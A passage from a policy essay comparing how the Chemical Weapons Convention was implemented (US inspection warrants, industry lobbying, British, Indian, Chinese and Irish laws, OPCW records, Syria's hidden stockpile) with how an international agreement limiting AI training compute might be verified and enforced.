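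For larger jobs, Lu suggests chips whose built-in software records only how much computing took place and where. A court might still treat this as a search, since the government would have required the device. But in 2005 the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff of a stopped car was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband. That case would be a fairly close precedent for a chip that reported only runs over the legal limit, but a much more distant one for a chip that sent the government a detailed log of every job.

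Congress could also put the main duty on the customer. Anyone renting more than a set number of chips would have to declare the model's size and the number of training tokens, and keep records to support both. Requiring every cloud contract to include consent to inspections would be a poor substitute, for the reason Rotunda gave about government contractors.

An inspector would still need a way to catch false figures. The sealed computer described earlier could do this by rerunning parts of the job inside the data center. It would have to process the customer's code and data, so the government should still get a warrant if the customer refused. But a warrant for one fixed test would be much easier to defend than one that let an inspector browse the files.

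## Why the chemical industry cooperated, and whether AI companies would

Warrants and court orders matter only when a company refuses to cooperate. The Justice Department told the Senate in 1996 that it expected most owners to admit inspectors, and noted that the chemical industry "strongly supports" the Convention. The industry's main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had helped design the inspections and was lobbying for the Convention. An AI agreement would be much easier to adopt and enforce if frontier developers behaved the same way.

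### From opposing one treaty to shaping the next

American chemical companies have not always welcomed arms control. Some made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Effects on the U.S. Chemical Industry*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1993) traces the industry's change in attitude to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their image.

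The association came out in favor of a global ban in 1978. The agency gives three reasons:

- Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not cost them any sales.
- They preferred helping to write the treaty to living with a bad one that others had written.
- Supporting a ban would improve the industry's image, and opposing one would do it serious harm.

In October 1987 the association's board made this its formal policy. A group of senior executives from ten companies met regularly with American officials to discuss the negotiations.

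In September 1989, Australia hosted a conference of companies and diplomats in Canberra. According to the prime minister, Hawke (1989), 65 governments attended. On 20 September, manufacturers of about 95% of the world's chemicals pledged to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, the big producers had until then disagreed about inspections, and developing countries held out longest because they feared that a ban would slow their economic growth. The pledge required little of those who joined it, and they included Iran and Iraq, although each had accused the other of using chemical weapons.

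The trial inspections took more effort. A report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989) describes one that West Germany carried out in February 1989 at a working plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical. The same month, American officials practised at an Akzo plant in West Virginia whose product had commercial uses but could also be used to make nerve agents. They practised again in March 1990 at a thiodiglycol plant in Baltimore. That September they tried out a challenge inspection, with managed access, at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Louisiana. By 1993, countries had held more than 200 trial inspections.

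In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to extend inspections to more plants. The draft rules covered plants that handled particular dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The companies proposed random inspections of every plant in the world capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden more evenly and make cheating harder. The US government liked the idea at first but then pulled back because the wider rules would have exposed some sensitive military sites, so the US companies were willing to accept more inspection than their own government was. The negotiators adopted part of the proposal.

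### Who objected in 1997

When the Senate took up the treaty, some senators found the chemical industry's support for it hard to believe. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports that a leading industry executive complained that they "acted surprised" whenever he lobbied for it.

The dispute peaked at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 15 April 1997. The association's president, Fred Webber, submitted a letter of support from about forty members of his board, including executives of Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Exxon Chemical. He said the industry had subjected the inspection rules to "live fire tests over and over again".

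The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, had pointed out in his opening statement that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary, who had argued that big companies get along well with big government and that regulation protects them from smaller competitors. Webber answered that a third of his members had sales below $100 million, and that only about 200 facilities would have to both file reports and admit inspectors. That figure was too low for the long run because it excluded plants making unlisted organic chemicals, which inspectors could visit after the first three years.

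Several companies objected:

- Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with 200 employees, supported the treaty's aim but feared that inspectors would learn its production methods.
- Ultramar Diamond Shamrock, an oil refiner, expected heavy paperwork at its three refineries.
- Spears Manufacturing, which made plastic pipe fittings, said it would postpone an expansion.
- The United States Business and Industrial Council, which spoke for about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, opposed the treaty outright.
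- Sterling Chemicals sent a letter full of misgivings, although one of its executives had just signed Webber's.

Some of this opposition rested on mistakes. Ultramar, which admitted that it did not understand the treaty thoroughly, listed chlorine, sulfur and ammonia among the chemicals it would have to report. None of them is on the treaty's schedules, and the rules exempted both oil refining and the makers of plastics.

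Dixie's objection was better. Its vice president, Ralph Johnson, explained that large companies often make bulk chemicals by methods that anyone can license or look up, so they compete on scale and location. A small specialty producer competes on know-how that nobody else has, and would lose it to an inspector who saw its reactors. Kathleen Bailey, the critic who had predicted 120 challenge inspections a year, supplied some evidence. In a mock inspection of an industrial plant, soil and water from outside the buildings had revealed the product and some details of the process.

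The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997). That was seven more than the two-thirds it needed. Industry support probably helped because it weakened the claim that the treaty would ruin American business, but nobody can say how many votes it changed.

### What compliance costs

Estimates made before the treaty took effect varied by a factor of fifty.

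| Estimate from | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The company in the first US trial inspection | Its staff's time | $10,000 |
| Dixie Chemical | One inspection | Up to about $50,000 |
| Sterling Chemicals | Preparing for and completing one inspection | At least $200,000 to $300,000 |
| Defense Department | Preparing a large or highly secret site | $200,000 to $500,000 |
| Ultramar Diamond Shamrock | A year's compliance at three refineries | Up to $500,000 |

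The low figure came from an exercise without foreign inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Pentagon's figures were probably too high, because they counted one-time expenses and too many staff. It expected the largest companies to need no significant increase in employees or spending, and small ones to carry a proportionately heavier burden.

The paperwork has turned out to be light. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that 725 respondents spend 15,815 hours a year on declarations and reports, or about 22 hours each. At $100 an hour, the paperwork would cost about $1.6 million a year in total, or $2,200 per respondent.

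Recent figures for the cost of inspections are harder to find. Companies must tell the Commerce Department what each inspection cost them, but the department does not publish these figures. Its *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* mentions that only two American sites have ever asked for and received a facility agreement. When the department invited comments on the reporting rules in March 2025, it got none. The lack of comments does not prove that the 725 respondents are happy with the rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the predictions made in 1997.

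### Which motive mattered most?

The trade restrictions got the most attention in 1997. The Convention lets parties trade Schedule 1 chemicals only with each other, and the same rule began to apply to Schedule 2 chemicals three years after the treaty took effect. Exporters of Schedule 3 chemicals must get a certificate from any buyer outside the treaty stating that the buyer will not misuse them. American negotiators had insisted on these restrictions to push other countries into joining, but the restrictions now threatened American exporters. The executive Remillard quoted put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year, and Clinton spoke of hundreds of millions.

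The threatened loss was at most about 1% of the industry's total exports, which Webber put at more than $60 billion. The association had also backed a ban since 1978, long before negotiators settled the treaty's trade rules. The restrictions therefore better explain the industry's hurry in April 1997 than its original support for the treaty.

Critics suspected a different commercial motive. The Heritage Foundation suggested that the association might be hoping to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such accusations shameful, but they had some basis. The Office of Technology Assessment had written that the treaty might eventually loosen American controls on exports to other member countries, and that this gave the industry "a strong incentive" to support it. But William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told the Senate that the treaty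 would not require any loosening for countries such as Iran, so companies could not be sure of gaining those sales.

Existing regulation helped indirectly. Companies already had staff who were used to dealing with inspectors, although they could not simply reuse their environmental reports, which covered different chemicals and had later deadlines. Companies also had a reason to want their foreign competitors regulated. The board wrote in its letter that the Convention "requires other nations to do what the United States is already doing".

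Concern for reputation and the chance to shape the rules are the motives that best fit the dates. The evidence for them comes largely from people close to the industry, who had reason to present its motives well. For example, Kyle Olson, one of the agency's main sources, had been the association's spokesman in Canberra. But these motives are not especially flattering, and they fit the industry's conduct. It spent years working on the inspection rules, which suggests it wanted more than a good image.

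These motives would have mattered little if the ban had restricted the companies' main business. Senator Joe Biden told the hearing that the rules for Schedule 1 chemicals would apply to just 11 American facilities. For nearly all the others, the treaty meant filing some forms and facing a small chance of inspection.

### The drug companies and the biological treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how an industry behaves when its incentives are different. The convention has been in force since 1975 but has no formal way to monitor compliance (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). In the 1990s, negotiators in Geneva began drafting a protocol to add one.

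The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's trade group, accepted annual declarations and investigations of suspected violations but objected to visits to plants that nobody had accused of a violation. When a draft proposed "clarification visits", industry leaders wrote to senior American officials to oppose them, according to the journalist Seachrist.

The chemical companies preferred routine inspections, partly because these would reduce the need for challenge inspections, which imply guilt, but the drug companies feared that any visit would imply guilt. Seachrist reported that Gillian Woollett, an official of their trade group, warned that a bad protocol could damage a company's reputation by linking it to biological weapons. She also worried about trade secrets and burdensome rules.

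The same trade group had urged the Senate to approve the chemical treaty, so the drug companies were not hostile to arms control in general. But they had more to lose from a biological inspection. A company may spend years engineering a microbe that produces a drug, and a few living cells on a swab can regrow into the whole strain. An inspector who stole the microbe would have much of what is needed to make the drug, while stealing a chemical company's catalyst would reveal only one step of a process.

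In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its negotiator said the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would put national security and business secrets at risk. He denied that lobbying by drug companies was the reason. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites the concern about proprietary information. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds that the government did not want to open some of its own activities to international scrutiny. The industry was therefore only partly to blame. It helped weaken the draft by demanding broad rights to shield its secrets, which gave officials a better case that the inspections would not work.

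Rejecting the protocol also did the United States very little harm. It remained a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, so its exporters faced no penalty like the one that worried chemical companies in 1997.

Some drug industry scientists were more cooperative later, after negotiations on the protocol had ended. CSIS, a Washington research institute, recruited more than a dozen industry experts to plan trial inspections and presented the chemical industry as the example to follow.

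### What AI companies have backed and resisted

So far, frontier developers have been more willing to show the government what they are doing than to let it stop them. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. The same month, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers and let the state sue them, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers who worked voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws. Anthropic endorsed the milder disclosure law that California later passed.

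Voluntary arrangements can be useful practice, as when the chemical companies' voluntary trial inspections gave negotiators tested procedures to put into the treaty. But advocacy groups no longer accept voluntary arrangements as a substitute for law. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations wrote to the Senate. They welcomed the companies' commitments to transparency but said that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

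A month later, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the company put its business interests first. The draft would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model, and would have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that the bill's private evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

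Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Hashim also credits the draft with good security provisions and with addressing AI systems that escape containment.

The episode does not prove that Anthropic is insincere about wanting regulation. The chemical companies also lobbied to protect themselves and got many of the protections they asked for. Hashim himself says the executive branch had targeted Anthropic, so the company had some reason to want a judge involved. The 1998 Act dealt with a similar fear by selecting plants for inspection under a neutral rule and requiring a judge to approve contested inspections. But when the chemical companies pushed for a major change in 1991, they asked for more inspections, while Anthropic's draft was, by Hashim's account, weaker than a bill already before Congress.

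OpenAI has since come closer to endorsing limits. In November, its chief scientist suggested that developers adopt common limits, which went further than promising transparency. But this was a proposal to other developers, not a request for a law.

### Which of the chemical motives exist for AI?

Concern for their reputation also gives AI companies a reason to cooperate. Frontier developers sell to the public, to other businesses and to governments, and the incidents of summer 2026 gave all three groups reasons for doubt. But AI developers can't disown frontier models, which are what they sell, whereas a chemical company could repair its image by renouncing weapons work it no longer did.

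AI companies want to shape the rules too, as Anthropic's draft shows. This motive gets stronger as a law becomes more likely. The chemical association reasoned that a treaty was coming with or without its help. If frontier developers think Congress will never act, they can do better by stalling than by cooperating.

Domestic regulation gives AI companies another reason to cooperate. They dislike having to follow a different law in each state and would make concessions to get a single national law. Once American law restricts them, they will also want their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions, as the chemical companies did. If so, strict domestic rules could make an AI treaty more popular with the companies. But the companies might instead spend their money lobbying to repeal the rules.

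The cost of compliance would depend on what the agreement requires. Declaring its chips and training runs might take an AI company a few weeks of staff time, a trivial expense next to its computing bill. Inspections would be affordable if they left the chips running, but shutting down the cluster of 25,000 H100s in the earlier example for a four-day visit would waste about $4.8 million, roughly ten times the highest cost estimate for a chemical site.

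Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than developers use for leading models. The nearest chemical equivalent would have been a treaty that barred Dow from making most of its plastics. No chemical company had to consider such a restriction, so the industry's support for the Convention is poor evidence that AI companies would accept a limit on training.

AI companies might accept a looser limit. Each developer spends heavily on larger models partly because its competitors do, so a limit that reliably bound all of them would save them all money. The current leader would have the most reason to agree, since a limit could make it harder for others to overtake it by outspending it. A company in third place would see the same limit as keeping it there. The chemical association had less of this problem, because the treaty hardly affected which of its members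 sold the most.

AI developers' secrets look more like those of drug companies than those of chemical companies, because a thief can use stolen weights directly, much like a stolen microbe. If inspectors need access to weights or training code, AI companies will probably resist, as the drug industry did, and with good reason. Checks that don't require access to the weights therefore make the agreement safer and easier for companies to accept.

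Rumsfeld's argument about big companies also applies to AI. The largest AI developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so they may support rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Support from the leading firms would help an AI act pass, but Congress should not take it as proof that the act is fair or that it is strict enough.

### Could chips or markets replace the trade restrictions?

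Trade pressure worked on the United States in 1997 because the Convention was about to take effect without it. Clinton noted that 70 other countries had already joined. American companies could see that their customers' governments would soon enforce trade restrictions against them.

An AI agreement could not easily put the same pressure on the United States or China. Without them, it would not cover most of the leading developers, so few governments would bother to bring it into force. The remaining countries would have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The European Union could refuse to let companies from countries outside the agreement sell AI services to its citizens. Losing the European market would hurt an American developer far more than a 1% drop in exports hurt the chemical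 industry. But these governments depend on the United States for trade or defense, and would hesitate to make such threats against it.

Since the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, an offer to supply them would probably do more to persuade China to join an agreement than a threat to withhold them. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW helps its members with peaceful uses of chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI. Sharing is harder for AI than for chemistry because the most useful thing to share may be a private company's product, which a government would have to pay for. Selling more chips to a rival also gives it the means to break the agreement, unless the chips have built-in monitoring that shows how they are used.

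If the United States and China both joined, chip restrictions would become much more useful. The main risk would then be that a developer moves to a country outside the agreement to escape the limits. Unlike a chemical company, which could build a plant almost anywhere with ordinary equipment, a frontier developer needs thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. If those suppliers could not ship to countries outside the agreement, a developer that moved there would have few chips to train on. Smuggling and better training methods would still weaken the restriction over time.

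## How other countries wrote the Convention into law, and how complete the record is

American chemical companies supported the Convention partly because it would put their foreign competitors under similar rules. Whether it did depended on what nearly 200 other governments wrote into their laws. Article VII sets out what each country's law must achieve but lets the country choose how. Britain, India, China and Ireland chose methods that give a facility's owner less chance to keep inspectors out than American law does.

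### A minister's signature in Britain

Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the Secretary of State decides whether inspectors may enter a site. To admit them, the minister signs an authorisation that describes the area, names the inspectors and gives the type of inspection. The inspectors then have every right of access in the Convention's Verification Annex. Routine and challenge inspections follow the same procedure, so the minister needs no more evidence to authorise a challenge inspection, which follows a foreign government's accusation, than a routine inspection of a site that a computer picked at random.

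The occupier may ask to see the authorisation, but until the inspection is over, no court may question its validity or hear a case that would delay the visit. Anyone who refuses an official's request without a reasonable excuse, or wilfully obstructs the inspectors, can be fined but not imprisoned. The fine has no fixed limit in the higher courts. Police officers may also use reasonable force to assist the inspection.

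When British officials want to search for a chemical weapon themselves, section 5 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* requires either the occupier's consent or a warrant from a magistrate, who must hear sworn evidence giving reasonable cause to believe that the weapon is there. Parliament treated treaty inspections differently from these searches, even when an inspection follows an accusation, whereas Congress treated an accusation as the start of a criminal search.

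The British system is weak because it depends on the minister, who "may" authorise an inspection but has no stated duty to do so. A minister could block an inspection by not signing the authorisation, although Britain would then be breaking the treaty. An American President can refuse an inspection only after determining that it may threaten national security.

The National Authority is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) says that the Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025.

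### India, China and Ireland

India's National Authority, the NACWC, is an office of the Cabinet Secretariat. The Indian Act's chapter on inspections, NACWC's *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, gives international inspectors their powers directly, so no minister or judge has to approve each visit. They can inspect anyone who handles scheduled chemicals or makes unlisted organic ones, and can carry out a challenge inspection anywhere. An Indian enforcement officer accompanies them and sits in on their interviews with staff.

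Indian magistrates can issue warrants to search for evidence of a crime. An authorised officer with reason to believe that evidence is hidden in a building can also enter without a warrant by day, and can break down the door if someone resists. To enter without a warrant at night, the officer must first record why waiting for one would let someone hide evidence or escape. This is close to the emergency exception that Congress left out of the 1998 Act.

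Wilfully refusing or delaying the inspectors is a criminal offence in India. Under the same law, a business that fails to register when required can face a fine of 100,000 rupees (a little over $1,000), three years in prison, or both, according to Tilak Marg's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000).

India, like the United States, forbids inspectors to send samples to a foreign laboratory. India's Parliament passed its ban in 2000, two years after Congress passed the American one. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service warned that the American ban might give other countries an excuse to adopt similar positions. The United States is badly placed to object to India's ban, whether or not India copied the idea.

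China's government issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the Convention was in force. A United Nations survey of weapons laws lists these regulations and China's criminal code as the basis of the Chinese ban on making chemical weapons. China's National Authority is an office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. ChemRadar, a regulatory news service, describes a ministry notice under which companies fill in national survey forms and help officials correct or supplement China's declarations.

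The ministry also arranges OPCW inspections, and no court has to approve them. The 1995 regulations set a fine of up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) for withholding data or obstructing officials, which is very little for a large chemical company. Permits probably matter more, because a company that turned inspectors away would later have to ask the same ministry for permission to operate. In 2018 the ministry proposed more detailed procedures for permits to produce and use controlled chemicals, along with stricter record-keeping, according to the compliance company Verisk 3E (2018).

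Ireland's law falls between the British and American ones. The Irish Statute Book's *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* (1997) lets authorised officers enter a declared site, or one facing a challenge inspection, at any reasonable time. They need a warrant only to use force. Ireland's National Authority is its workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Authority. The American Act of 1998 bars the equivalent US agency, OSHA, from accompanying inspectors, so the exclusion was a concession to American industry that the treaty did not require.

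| Country | Who can open the site | When a court is involved | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The owner, or a judge | Whenever the owner refuses | Up to $25,000 a day and a year in prison, once there is a warrant |
| Britain | A minister | Only after the inspection | A fine |
| India | Inspectors, under the Act itself | Only for criminal searches, and not always then | Criminal prosecution |
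| China | The industry ministry | Not before entry | A fine of up to 50,000 yuan |
| Ireland | Authorised officers | Before officials use force | Criminal prosecution |

For routine inspections, the American warrant changes little in practice, because the judge must grant it promptly if the paperwork is in order. The owner gets an outside check that the OPCW chose the plant fairly, and the government is delayed by a day or two at most. American and British law differ much more on challenge inspections. If the United States accused a British company, a minister's signature would be enough to let inspectors in, whereas if Britain accused an American company that refused entry, inspectors could enter only if the evidence satisfied a judge.

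That asymmetry is tolerable while nobody requests challenge inspections. It would be harder to defend in an AI agreement, because the country with the most AI developers would also give them the strongest right to refuse inspection.

### Three years without American plants

Because the United States had not submitted its industry declaration, OPCW inspectors had no plants to visit in one of the world's largest chemical industries. They did visit American military sites. According to the Arms Control Association, a US intelligence official said there were no known attempts to steal national security or business information during those early inspections.

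Other countries received the inspections that would have gone to American companies. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported protests from European governments, whose countries had received close to 60% of industry inspections in 1998. In Britain that year, inspectors made four visits to Schedule 2 sites, though only nine organisations had declared any Schedule 2 activity. The prospect of another year without American inspections also complicated the OPCW's budget for 2000.

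Like the United States, other parties were late. At an early stage, only 78 of 108 parties had filed their declarations, nearly half of those had filed after the deadline, and many of the declarations were incomplete. But the American delay made it harder for the United States to press the others.

The Commerce Department published its regulations at the end of 1999. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States then planned to declare its Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants by 28 April 2000 and the others later. Inspections began in May 2000, three years after the treaty took effect. Goldman (2002), whose Commerce Department office handled them, said there had been 35 inspections so far and more than 700 declarations a year.

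Other parties then improved their declarations. Beginning in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association, several countries that had reported no relevant industry began to declare some, and others corrected their figures. The Technical Secretariat had begun searching public trade databases to see where dual-use chemicals were going. The sequence suggests that outside records helped expose gaps in the declarations, although American participation may also have made other governments more willing to fill them.

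### The 2003 action plan

In October 2003, more than six years after the Convention took effect, about 60% of parties had told the OPCW what measures they had taken, and only about a third had reported legislation covering all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025).

The parties responded with the OPCW's *Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII Obligations* (2003), which gave them until November 2005 to pass the necessary laws and asked those that needed help to say so. According to an American diplomatic cable published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, the plan nearly failed because India and Iran threatened to block it. The American delegation and a Spanish diplomat, Consuelo Femenia, had to negotiate the text with them. The wording they settled on included a statement that it was "imperative" for members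 to meet their obligations.

India had reason to be sensitive about deadlines because its Parliament had passed the implementing law in 2000, but the government had not yet brought it into force. According to India Code, the government's database of statutes, most of the Act took effect on 1 July 2005, four months before the plan's target date. The timing suggests that the plan had some influence, but India may have been ready anyway.

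Many parties missed the target, and in November 2005 they agreed on the OPCW's *Follow-up to the Plan of Action Regarding the Implementation of Article VII* (2005). Nobody punished the parties that were late. The more lasting change was that the Secretariat began tracking which laws each party had passed, and it has reported on this every year since a further decision in 2009. It also reviews draft laws and pairs experienced National Authorities with new ones. In one recent case, it invited four decision-makers from a single country to persuade them that they needed a law.

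By 2013, 107 parties had laws covering what the OPCW calls the initial measures. These include the ban, penalties, control of scheduled chemicals, jurisdiction over citizens abroad and a National Authority. That figure, more than half of the parties, is not strictly comparable with the earlier figure of about a third, because the parties replaced their checklist in 2013 after deciding that the old one was ineffective.

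Progress has since been slow. The OPCW counted 130 parties with complete initial measures at the end of July 2025, or 67% of the total. That is 23 more than in 2013, an increase of fewer than two a year. At the same rate, the remaining 63 parties would need another 33 years. Thirty-six of them have part of the required legislation, and 27 have none or have not reported any. All of the 27 except Eritrea and Papua New Guinea say they have a draft, though some countries' drafts have been stuck for years.

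### Laws on paper

A party can count among the 130 without giving inspectors any right to enter a plant. The initial measures are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants to declare, and the OPCW counts the rules for industry separately. In 2025, 118 parties reported full legal powers for inspectors and 12 reported partial ones. In 2013, 95 reported full powers. Many of the remaining parties have no relevant plants, which makes the gap less important, but the OPCW says some parties with such plants have yet to report the additional measures.

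The figures come from governments' own reports. In 2025, 136 parties answered the OPCW's yearly request for information, and the OPCW generally kept the status of the others unchanged from previous reports. Only 9 of the 27 parties without a reported law replied. Some governments told the OPCW that they lacked complete information about their own legislation. The number of parties reporting rules for initial declarations by industry fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025. Eighteen countries are unlikely to have repealed such rules, so the drop probably reflects changes in how they filled in the forms.

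A national law can also fall out of date when the Convention changes. In November 2019, after Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, the parties agreed to add that family of chemicals to Schedule 1. The change bound every party from June 2020. Five years later, the OPCW could confirm that only 82 parties had put it into effect in domestic law. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 had not made the change or had not said whether they had.

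Some national laws refer directly to the Convention's schedules of chemicals, so a change to the treaty can take effect without a new vote. Others copy the list into a statute or regulation, which officials then have to amend. Copying would cause more trouble for an AI agreement, because its compute limit might need revising every year.

### Who gets inspected

Roughly 5,000 industrial sites around the world are open to routine inspection. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that inspectors made 200 industry visits in 39 countries in 2025:

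| Type of site | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

At that rate, inspectors would visit the average site once every 25 years, although they visit the more dangerous categories more often. Britain received 40 inspections of plants making unlisted chemicals between 2016 and 2025. It had about 77 declared sites of that type on average, which works out at one visit per site every 19 years.

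These intervals are long, but far shorter than the 500 years implied by the estimate Yoo cited for the number of American sites, which was much too high. Even if all of the roughly 725 American respondents were in the lower-risk groups, the limit of 20 visits a year would allow each to be visited about once every 36 years.

The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's ambassador, Rampling (2026), supported "restoring" the figure of 241, the norm before the pandemic. But the Director-General warned in March that rising travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan unfeasible. Late payments by members had also forced the organisation to draw €3 million from its reserves the year before.

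The reported results of individual inspections are generally good. The British government says that all five of its inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial plants, ended without unresolved issues. This is decent evidence that those sites had declared their work accurately, but much weaker evidence about sites that nobody declared.

### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria shows how far the formal record can differ from the facts. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, and by 2014 the OPCW had verified that Syria's declared stockpile had been destroyed. President Bashar al-Assad's forces nevertheless kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*).

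The OPCW had suspected for years that the declaration was false, but it learned much more after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government gave inspectors access to sites, former weapons experts and more than 50,000 pages of documents. By March 2026, the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 questions it had raised about Syria's declarations, and more than 100 locations might have been involved in the program. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared.

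Inspectors can lose track of evidence even when a government cooperates. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. The OPCW had asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place. When the team arrived, officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day, the Syrian authorities said the cylinders had left the base in December and had reportedly been destroyed at a local scrapyard. Inspectors went there and found what may have been pieces of them.

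Implementing legislation could not have stopped Assad from using chemical weapons, because such laws work only if the government wants to enforce them. Laws implementing an AI agreement would have the same weakness if a party's own military or intelligence service ran a secret training program, or if the government protected a company that did. Counting laws and inspections would then falsely reassure other parties.

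### What the European Commission can already do

Outside the United States, an AI agreement could build on existing law. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, several of the powers it would need. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will. This notice is close to a chemical declaration, and the threshold is one-tenth of California's.

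The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer and test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or for the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it.

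A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The 1998 Act's penalty for obstruction, at $25,000 a day, would take about 66 years to reach that amount. As in Britain, no judge has to approve the request first, though the company can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

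A law amending the Act took effect in July 2026 and postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began on 2 August. The amendment also gave the AI Office the lead in supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so a developer such as OpenAI will deal less with separate national regulators.

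These powers would leave large gaps in enforcing an international agreement. They depend on a developer offering its model in the EU, so a company that trained a model in Texas and used it only internally could largely avoid them. The Commission can take a dangerous model off the market but has no general power to forbid a training run. The rules for models also give it no express right to enter a data center and count the chips. The Act does not cover military or national security uses.

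EU competition law offers a better model for entry. The Commission can send officials into a company's offices to look for evidence of a cartel. If the company resists and national law requires a court order, the judge can check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot question whether the inspection is necessary. This protects the company more than British law protects a chemical plant, and gives inspectors more certainty of entry than an American criminal warrant does.

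Sharing the results would require another agreement. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have arrangements to protect it. The Act does not clearly cover sharing with an international inspectorate, so the EU would probably have to add one to the list of permitted recipients.

### China's filing and security assessments

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system. When officials inspect a service, the company must give them technical help and explain how the algorithm works, where its training data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it. Officials can order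 a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules.

On paper, Chinese regulators can therefore learn more about a model's training than American ones can. But much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. Companies give their models large sets of questions to check whether the models refuse the ones they should. A model could pass and still be very good at finding ways into foreign computer networks. The rules set no compute threshold, and they exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China. A developer would not have to file anything about a secret training run until it launched a product.

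China's chemical regulations come closer to what an AI agreement would need, because they control production itself. Requiring a permit for large training runs would similarly let officials act before a model existed. The Chinese government could probably introduce this requirement quickly, since it can issue regulations without a vote in the legislature.

Other governments would want to check what China declared, but neither China's AI rules nor the EU's gives foreign inspectors a right to enter a data center. China has accepted foreign inspectors in its chemical plants for decades, so its officials are familiar with the idea. In Europe, new EU legislation or national laws like Ireland's would have to grant the right of entry.

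## What an AI implementing act would contain, and how far current US bills go

No American law gives foreign inspectors a right to enter a data center. Congress would have to create that right, along with most of the other powers an international AI agreement would require.

### The act, part by part

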